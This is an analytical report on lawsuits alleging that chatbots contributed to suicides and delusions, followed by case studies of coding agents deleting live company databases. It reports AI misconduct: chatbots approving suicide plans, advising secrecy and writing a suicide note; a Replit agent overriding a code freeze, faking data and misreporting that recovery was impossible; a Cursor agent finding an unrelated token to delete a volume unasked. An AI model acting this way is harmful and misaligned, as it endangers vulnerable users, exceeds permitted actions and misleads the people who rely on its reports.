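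Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out that ChatGPT made things worse. They mean that he was at high risk before he opened the app and might have died without it, but also that approval of his plans was more dangerous to him than to most people. In Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the lawyer Jay Edelson promises to show a jury that Raine would be alive today if not for OpenAI's decisions. That is a much stronger claim than that ChatGPT assisted his suicide, and the log alone can't prove it.

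The timing also leaves the question open. The attempts listed in the complaint all date from his last three weeks, when he was using ChatGPT very heavily. But he had written on 10 March that he had come close many times, and worsening depression could have caused both the attempts and the heavy use. The published messages are strong evidence that ChatGPT gave information, advised secrecy and failed to interrupt, but it remains uncertain whether he would have survived without it.

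### Zane Shamblin and Jonathan Gavalas

Zane Shamblin had recently finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University. He first used ChatGPT for homework and recipes, but Tuquero reports that, according to his family, the conversations became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He and the chatbot began telling each other "I love you".

He spent about four and a half hours of his last night, in July 2025, talking to ChatGPT. According to his family's complaint, he told it what he intended and how far he had got with his preparations. ChatGPT allegedly wrote that it was not there to stop him, told him that he was ready rather than rushing, and sent an approving farewell about two hours before his death. When he considered waiting to attend his brother's graduation, it allegedly replied that missing it would be a matter of timing, not a failure.

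Raine's complaint describes months of conversation, and people could disagree about when the danger became clear. Shamblin allegedly stated his intention while he was acting on it, so recognising the emergency did not require a long history. In his remark about the graduation, he offered a reason to stay alive for at least a while, and almost any reply that took it seriously would have been better than the one alleged. However, the messages come from his family's lawyers, and the conversation in the surrounding hours might include attempts to dissuade him.

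Jonathan Gavalas died on 2 October 2025 after long conversations with Gemini. In a lawsuit, his father alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas he was carrying out a covert plan to free his sentient AI wife while federal agents pursued him. He also alleges that the conversations led Gavalas to attempt a mass-casualty attack near an airport, and that Gemini came to present death as a way for Gavalas to join his AI wife. Google has said that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

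Google's reply resembles OpenAI's in the Raine case and may be just as compatible with the allegations. Gavalas's case also has a difficulty that Raine's lacks, because a man who believes he is leaving to join his wife may not think of himself as suicidal, and may take a hotline number as irrelevant or as part of the plot. The chatbot can encourage him simply by continuing the story. Pierre's bargain with Eliza and the talk of "timelines" in Michael Lines's complaint also present suicide as something else. A user's delusion may also make a model less likely to intervene, as in the example from *Lost in Delusion*.

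### A therapist that could call nobody

Sophie Rottenberg's case is harder to judge because ChatGPT gave her much of the advice that critics want chatbots to give. She was a public health policy analyst and had left her job in Washington and moved in with her parents. She told ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt she had found on Reddit. Most of her other conversations were about recipes, job applications and names for a puppy, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

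When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT told her she was brave to share this and gave her a six-step plan. It advised her to see a professional, list people she could contact in an emergency, and call 988. She already had a human therapist, but neither the therapist nor her parents nor her best friend knew that she was suicidal. ChatGPT twice refused to write her a suicide note, but the third time she asked, it wrote the one she left for her parents.

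A friend who knew what Rottenberg had told ChatGPT could have gone to her parents, but ChatGPT had no way to alert them. In May 2026, more than a year after her death, OpenAI introduced an optional feature that can notify someone the user has chosen. Even in early 2025, though, a chatbot could have asked better questions. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thinks ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's requests rather than to her state of mind. It never explored why she did not want to tell her therapist.

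Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without Harry the people around her daughter would have seen more of this distress, and that she might have lived. In her account, the chatbot displaced the family without saying anything hostile about them. This is plausible, since confiding in someone brings relief and Rottenberg may have found enough of it with the chatbot. But she was ashamed of being ill and might have told nobody at all. We can't tell from her log whether the chatbot replaced another confidant or was the only one she would accept. The note is a clearer failure, because ChatGPT had already refused the same request.

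### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, died on 22 April 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists his family's suit among 13 filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October. His lawyers say ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes him as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

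The allegation depends largely on the word "unprompted", which could be checked against the log. Teenagers often raise such questions themselves. Raine once asked ChatGPT to classify his view that life was meaningless. It explained nihilism and absurdism, added that people can still choose how to live, and asked what mattered to him, which is roughly what a decent teacher might do. The case for encouragement is weak if Habib's conversations were like that one, but strong if ChatGPT argued over three months that death was a release.

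The police finding does not settle the matter, because investigators can look for a quarrel, a breakup or bullying but could miss a hidden illness. Rottenberg hid hers from a therapist and from her father, who studies depression. Habib's conversations also took place after OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, so his case may involve a newer version of ChatGPT, whereas the deaths of Raine and Shamblin involved GPT-4o. Abstract talk about suffering is also much harder for a safety system to detect than a question about suicide methods.

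### People whom chatbots help

Chatbots probably do help some people in crisis, as Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR while warning that their safeguards can fail. Chatbots are free, available at any hour, and easier to confide in than a parent. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, about 30 of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

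The survey is weak evidence of how often this happens. Replika's users had chosen to use it, the researchers had no comparison group, and people whom a chatbot had pushed towards suicide were less likely to be alive to answer. Tests of chatbots' replies are more systematic but don't follow real users. A RAND Corporation study covered by Fortune (2025) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally avoided answering the riskiest questions about suicide but were inconsistent on others. In the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots often failed to discourage self-harm or direct users to help.

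Even excellent evidence that chatbots help people on average would not refute the families' claims. If a chatbot drew 1,000 people back from suicide and pushed ten towards it, those ten would still have been harmed. To find out whether someone was one of the ten, investigators would need that person's chat log and history. They would also need to establish the order of events, because a chatbot may help someone in January and endanger the same person in April.

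These deaths also don't show that chatbots increase suicide overall. As with psychosis, some cases would occur by coincidence, because OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT conversations. But coincidence can't explain a chatbot's reply telling a boy to keep his family from finding out.

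## What courts have been asked to decide

Families and former users are asking American courts to hold chatbot companies liable for the deaths and illnesses described above. Most rulings so far concern which claims may go forward, not what happened. The most important ruling came in a Florida case that later settled.

### The ruling in Garcia

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had licensed its model and rehired the founders. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

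Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed in her *Order* (2025) of 21 May. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because she did not consider the company's conduct outrageous in the legal sense.

Google argued that it had only invested in Character.AI and provided services to it. But Garcia alleged that the model originated at Google, and that in 2021 Google refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, citing its safety policies. Conway thought one could infer from these allegations that Google knew the product was defective. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's critique of the ruling, points out that Google may have believed the problem was fixed by the time Character.AI launched.

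News outlets reported in January 2026 that the parties had settled. No appeals court ruled on Conway's reasoning, and her decision as a trial judge in Florida does not bind the California judges handling most of the suits against OpenAI.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if the company was careful. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove that the provider was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

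The best argument for OpenAI is that ChatGPT gives its users words. Courts generally don't treat ideas or information as products, so a publisher is not strictly liable for bad advice in a book. The families answer that they object to ChatGPT's design, including its humanlike mannerisms, its sycophancy, its pressure to keep the conversation going and its memory, which stores intimate details. OpenAI built these features once and supplied them to millions of people, much as a carmaker does with brakes.

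Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" it contained. The defects she cited included a lack of age checks and of ways to report a problem. Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

His objection is weak for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. It is stronger for sycophancy, the alleged defect that matters most in the delusion cases, because sycophancy appears only in the chatbot's words. But developers produce it through training, and an expert could measure it across thousands of test conversations without objecting to any particular opinion, so it still seems closer to a design defect. Courts may not need one answer for all software. Chambers' *Product Liability and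 Safety 2026* (2026) describes judges asking whether particular features work like the parts or safety mechanisms of an ordinary product.

### Whether the output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits courts' power to award damages for speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, says in its case summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. If chatbot replies get the same protection, many of the families' claims could fail.

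Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Goldman notes that the company thereby avoided saying who the speaker was, which might have exposed it to other claims, such as defamation. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

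This left the company free to raise the argument again once there was evidence. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by the plaintiff's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, said that the outputs "are not protected speech", but Conway had not decided that question.

Garcia's best argument was that the First Amendment protects human expression, and a language model predicts words without meaning anything by them. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes her lawyers as saying that humans can't examine many of the functions that produce the output. The digital-rights group EFF replies that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of both developers and users. It warns that if the output had no First Amendment protection, officials could ban chatbots that criticise the government.

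EFF's example is convincing because such a ban would restrict what people can read, even if no human wrote the sentences. But the families could still win, because the law punishes fraud and threats, which also consist of words. A court could protect a chatbot's political statements without protecting advice to a suicidal boy on hiding an injury. The issue is also before a federal court in Florida, where a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

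### Duty and foresight

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it. That duty depends partly on whether the company could foresee the harm. Conway found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI to the public. She also allowed a claim for failure to warn, since Garcia said she would have stopped her son using the app if she had known its dangers. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. According to Garcia's complaint, even her son's therapist did not know he used it.

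In the Florida State suit, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is a serious argument, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can know that some will certainly be dangerous without knowing which ones.

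The evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm is more specific in Adam Raine's case. According to his parents' complaint, OpenAI's moderation system had repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning is less useful to his parents, because the company published it six months after his death. Relying on the flags also carries a risk, because a company that is liable only for dangers it detected may prefer not to look for them. A better test would be whether a careful company would have detected the danger.

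Foresight is easiest to prove when someone has warned the company. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that it fuelled his delusions about her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required little of the company, and it did not decide whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.

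Some plaintiffs rely on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. They cite California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Proving that the conduct was deliberate is likely to be the obstacle. Nobody can sue the chatbot itself, so the plaintiffs would probably have to prove what people at OpenAI knew and intended.

### Whether the chatbot caused the death

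OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, citing a "full reading" of his chat history, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company pointed to his earlier suicidal thoughts and to breaches of its terms of use, and said he had obtained detailed information about suicide from a website and another AI system.

ChatGPT's answers about methods may have made no difference if he could find the same information elsewhere. This argument does not cover the replies that approved of his plans, or those that discouraged him from confiding in his mother, which responded to what he said about her in a way a website could not.

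Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between someone else's earlier wrong and the death. The families' best answer is that a suicide can't break that link when it is the danger the safeguards were supposed to prevent. California law also helps them, because a defendant's conduct needs to be only a substantial factor in the death, not the sole cause, and a victim's existing vulnerability does not excuse the defendant. But the conduct usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the person would have died anyway.

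A jury has to decide only whether the Raines' claims are more likely true than not, so it could reasonably find for them on evidence that a researcher would call inconclusive.

### Where the suits stand

The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits against the company followed in November. Four of the seven concern deaths, including that of Zane Shamblin, and three are by living plaintiffs, among them Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate these eight suits with four later ones. The executor of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, filed one of those four.

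Coordination leaves the suits separate but puts them before one judge, who can decide shared disputes once. OpenAI supported it, while the Raines and Adams's executor opposed it. The order set no trial date and paused all twelve suits until a coordination judge took over, so the Raines, who had sued first, stood to lose time. The proceeding's official name, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, does not mean that the court has decided ChatGPT is a product.

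By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court there could soon be 50 or more, and that the litigation could take years. The San Francisco Focal put the number at 33 on 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman.

Other private suits are outside this proceeding. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a second suit over the killing of Adams and the suicide of her son, because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not address OpenAI's responsibility. Jonathan Gavalas's father is suing Google over Gemini. Google developed and runs Gemini, so it can't argue, as it did in Garcia, that it merely supported another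 company's chatbot.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in a court in its own state. These eight states share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and the ease of getting round its safeguards. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

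A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers generally does not have to prove that the product killed a particular person. The attorneys general may therefore avoid the hardest question for the families, which is whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. A victory for the states would be little evidence on that question.

### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Chambers notes that discovery can cover design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, even in cases the company eventually wins. This matters because chat logs don't show what a model's developer knew. The Raines allege that OpenAI weakened safeguards and cut short its safety testing before releasing GPT-4o. Internal messages and sworn testimony could confirm or refute this allegation.

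The families also face discovery requests. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Their lawyer called the requests "despicable". But OpenAI disputes what caused Adam's death, and people who knew him might have evidence that isn't in the chat log.

Most of what the public has seen so far comes from lawyers' filings and announcements. In their petition for coordination, the plaintiffs state that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", although researchers have not established this. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published the petition in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and warned readers that the petition was "a partisan presentation". Both sides also select from the same logs. OpenAI emphasises how often ChatGPT directed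 Adam to seek help. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the Raines' lawyers, emphasises in its *Litigation Case Study* how often ChatGPT mentioned suicide and leaves out its directions to seek help.

In a press release about the lawsuit brought by Mathias Habib's family, Tech Justice Law (2026) said that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations. But The San Francisco Focal reports that, according to the suit, the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT may still have introduced the darker ideas itself. Regardless of who raised philosophy, the suit's more serious allegation is that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and that it did not end the conversation.

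Conway's order states that Setzer "became addicted to the app", which is an allegation from the complaint that she had to assume was true. Quoting the sentence as a finding would be misleading.

Sealing and settlement can keep the best evidence from the public. A judge may have good reason to seal a dead teenager's private messages, but readers then can't check either side's account of them. A settlement usually ends discovery and leaves the disputed facts undecided. A company may settle because its own documents are damaging, or because it wants to avoid a long trial against a grieving mother. The settlement in Garcia is therefore weak evidence of what caused the death of Garcia's son.

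## Coding agents that deleted company databases

When coding agents deleted live data, most of the evidence became public within days, because the people who lost the data and the companies that supplied the tools posted their own accounts. The three best-documented cases are those at SaaStr in July 2025, DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and PocketOS in April 2026. All three businesses got their data back, but the founders of SaaStr and PocketOS announced their losses before they knew they would, so some early reports describe a permanent loss.

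### Replit's agent and SaaStr

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a web service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests, a practice known as vibe coding. On the seventh day he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), but within two days the agent had deleted his app's live database.

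Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. A file of standing instructions read "No more changes without explicit permission", as Analytics India Magazine reports, and another rule required the agent to show him every proposed change first. In its own account, SaaStr reports eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters. But in The Register's article, Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings directly follows a passage on fake records, so the warnings may have been about those instead.

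The app used one database for both development and live data, so the agent could reach the real records whenever it worked on the code. SaaStr had not realised this. According to screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent made some queries that came back empty, then ran a command it called a "push", assuming this was safe. In projects like this, a push usually changes the structure of the database to match the code, and it can delete data. The live database had held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, so the empty results are odd. The queries may have failed for some other reason, or an earlier command may already have removed the data. The chat screenshots are not enough to determine which happened without a full command log.

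Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. It said it had, called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. When asked to rate the severity of its actions, it answered 95 out of 100. The Stack quotes it as writing, "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it."

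The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it ran the command, and parts of it were wrong. The agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", but Lemkin had been building with Replit for nine days. It also told him that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of this one. On 19 July he reported that he had tried the rollback anyway and it had worked. As The Stack points out, Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it was probably making up a plausible answer. The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, since a customer who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

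The agent had also fabricated data. On 18 July Lemkin complained that it had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and lying about a test of the software. In a later video, he described a database of 4,000 fictional people. The agent does not seem to have invented these people to hide the deletion, since The Register lists them among the agent's other errors and Lemkin complained about fake data before he posted about the lost database.

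Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, writing that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this was unacceptable. His admission is strong evidence because it was against the company's interest. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV, and said Replit was starting to separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin reported that when he tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds. Replit had no setting that enforced a freeze, so Lemkin's freeze was only text in the model's context.

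### Claude Code and DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, is unusually useful because he wrote it after recovering his data and blamed himself. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a separate website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

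He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, databases and networks. Terraform lists what it has created in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list. Claude Code advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform found an empty list and started to build everything again. He had expected five or six new resources, but it planned about a hundred. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that he was running the agent in a mode that skips requests for permission, so the agent had begun creating them before he could react. He stopped it and asked it to remove the duplicates. According to the interview, he told it that the existing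 system was production and must not be touched, and that it should show him a list before deleting anything.

While Claude Code was deleting duplicates, Grigorev copied an archive from his old computer and told the agent about it. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with an old one. Grigorev did not notice that the file now listed the real course platform instead of the new duplicates. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy" because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings.

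Rootly's summary says Grigorev approved the command. Grigorev says he saw it and did not stop it, which is close to approving it in a mode without permission requests. His timeline also mentions "auto-approve", an option that skips Terraform's usual confirmation request. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, but the missing file alone would not have deleted anything. If the agent had run "destroy" before unpacking the archive, it would have removed only the duplicates.

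AWS had deleted the nightly backups along with the database. Grigorev upgraded to a more expensive support plan, and AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

He wrote, "This incident was my fault," citing his reliance on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He repeated in the interview that he did not blame Claude, but said that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run "destroy", because he knew exactly what that would do.

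### Cursor and PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He kept his data with a hosting company called Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. By Crane's account, posted the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it happened as follows:

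1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the PocketOS system, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that login details did not match.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage that holds a database on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed an access token, which is a kind of password for programs and has nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model predicts. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.
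4. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. But the token also allowed its holder to do anything else on the account, including deleting volumes.
5. The agent sent the token and the volume's identification number to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The API deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups with it, so they disappeared as well.

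The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." It quoted the instruction "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" and said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume "would be scoped to staging only". It also quoted a rule against destructive "git commands".

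That conclusion goes too far, because git is a program for tracking versions of code and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. The instruction not to guess fits better. Crane does not quote any instruction to leave the production database alone, which makes his case different from Lemkin's. If the agent's explanation is accurate, it was trying to delete test data, but the request Crane published contains only a volume number and does not show what the model thought the volume was.

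Railway confirmed in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on Crane's machine and that the API deleted the production volume immediately, with no way for the customer to undo it. Deletions through Railway's website had a 48-hour grace period, which Railway has since added to the API. Railway had recovered the database by the time it published this account, and it said that the customer was "back up with all their data".

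Railway and Crane disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each one was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already create tokens for a single project or environment, but conceded that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane seems to be wrong about environments but may be right about operations. A token for managing a live service's domains would presumably need access to the production environment, and Abdelwahab's description of project tokens doesn't suggest that they could allow domain changes but block volume deletion, so a narrower token might still have allowed the deletion.

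They also disagree about the backups. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quoted, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Crane had no way of knowing this, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. According to a reply in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the safeguard that saved PocketOS exists for deleted volumes, so the situation was very different for a customer who had erased data from inside a database. The safeguard might not have helped PocketOS if the agent had deleted only the tables on the volume.

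Crane blamed Cursor for rules that did not restrain its agent, and Railway for the token, the missing confirmation and the backups. Many people online blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Crane's account is self-reported but that anyone can test the defect in authority it describes. Railway then confirmed most of the technical details, so Crane is no longer the only source for the chain of events.

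### Other reports

In a similar case in July 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, erased the live database of a personal website, according to a developer's Reddit post retold by Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent had direct access to the database and ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command empties and rebuilds a scratch copy, called a "shadow" database, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. This wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and ratings. Two tables were not recreated even as empty ones, because the outdated files used for the rebuild did not mention them.

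The agent then stopped work, told the developer that the database was gone and said it was at fault, apparently before anyone had asked. This was far more useful than the Replit agent's claim that recovery was impossible. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources. The only source for the case is one person's post, but the mechanism is easy to check because the command is designed to empty the shadow database.

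Several other reports from the second half of 2026 concern personal files. Tom's Hardware published *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, in which the agent misidentified a home directory as a temporary backup, and *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* involves links that make one folder appear inside another, so that deleting the contents of one can empty the other. In such cases, the location was not what the agent's command was written to handle.

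Some reports of agents deleting data remain unproven on the public evidence, including one about the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge*. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an agent had erased the finished season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, though that phrase could cover an employee who gave an agent too much access.

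Vanlightly recounts a report that Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted a user's files within days of the Replit incident. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), a study of 30 episodes that users of coding agents reported publicly, describes a better-documented Gemini CLI case. A developer wrote rules forbidding dangerous commands, and the tool listed 14 of the rules as active, but the agent twice deleted a branch, a separate line of work on the code. Another contributor reproduced the fault and found that the software loaded the rules but did not enforce them for this type of command. The developer restored the branch from a remote copy.

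Reports about Google's Antigravity and Amazon's Kiro are harder to assess. A user said Antigravity had wiped a whole drive. A newspaper reported that Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of an AWS system in December 2025, causing an outage. Amazon attributed the outage to an employee's misconfigured permissions, not to the AI.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers a wider collection of 207 incidents and demonstrated exploits. Agents deleted files in 39 per cent of them and wrote to files in 44 per cent, for example by replacing real content with placeholders, which can destroy as much as deletion. In 42 per cent, the harm reached files outside the project the agent was working on.

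### The agents' actions and the missing barriers

Each of the three main losses happened because the agent took an action and no barrier stopped it or made it harmless. The person in charge also contributed in each case.

| Case | What the agent did | What was missing | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Ran a database command during a freeze | Separate development and live databases | Relied on written instructions |
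| DataTalks.Club | Replaced the state file, then proposed and ran "destroy" | Deletion protection and independent backups | Turned off permission requests and let the command run |
| PocketOS | Took a token from an unrelated file and deleted a volume | A limited token, a confirmation step and a delay | Stored a powerful token where the agent could read it |

The agent bears the most responsibility in the PocketOS case. The task did not call for deleting anything, and the agent had to search for the means to do it. Reporting the mismatch and waiting would have delayed Crane by a few minutes. At SaaStr, the agent made a change despite an explicit instruction not to, although a careful programmer might also have missed that the database was shared. The agent bears the least responsibility in the DataTalks.Club case. Grigorev overruled good advice that Claude Code gave at the start, and he watched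 the last command run. But the agent also caused the confusion that made the command so destructive, by replacing the state file and then proposing a deletion based on it.

Crane's rules and Lemkin's freeze were both text, which a model may or may not act on. Yan uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary that someone relies on when they let an agent proceed, and finds that people base it on things as different as enforced settings, written requests and the agent's past habits. In 17 of the 30 episodes Yan studied, a control existed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. In one of the others, a user wrote "only old files, show me first", and the agent deleted thousands of current notes. No user reported noticing the problem before the action began. Yan chose well-documented cases, so these counts don't show how common each kind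 of failure is.

### The access-control objection

Engineers often object that these are ordinary access-control failures and have little to do with AI. In their view, a program had a password that gave it too much access, and something would eventually have misused it. Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a script. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) attributes the harm more broadly to the combination of model behaviour, credentials, tools and delegated authority.

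An experiment gives the objection some support. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built two offline copies of a small software project based on the Replit case, each with a code freeze in force and a bug to fix. In the first copy, running the project's tests wiped the production database, while in the second the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the first copy and in none of the 15 sessions with the second.

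The zero in the controls is unsurprising, because the researchers design each control so that even a reckless agent can't cause the harm. It confirms that separating the databases works, which few engineers would doubt. The copies also differ from the Replit case in that their hazard is a set of tests, whereas the Replit agent described its command as a push.

The objection is harder to reconcile with the other half of the sessions, in which agents had the same access to the same shared database and did not wipe it. Something about each run determines whether an agent destroys what its access allows it to.

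Wang and colleagues then left the models' access unchanged but added a warning after each tool output. The warning named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would drop the production database. Harm fell for all five models they tested, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell to 2 per cent. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm remained between 83 and 98 per cent. If the failure were strictly one of access control, a warning would not have reduced the harm. The result also suggests that the agents often had not taken the hazard into account, which matters for whether they knowingly disobeyed.

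Across their full set of 108 replications of 96 incidents, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent in the controls. Of the 72 incidents they studied that had caused real harm, 62 had no attacker. The agents carried out the task but missed an ordinary danger, such as a test that ran against a live database.

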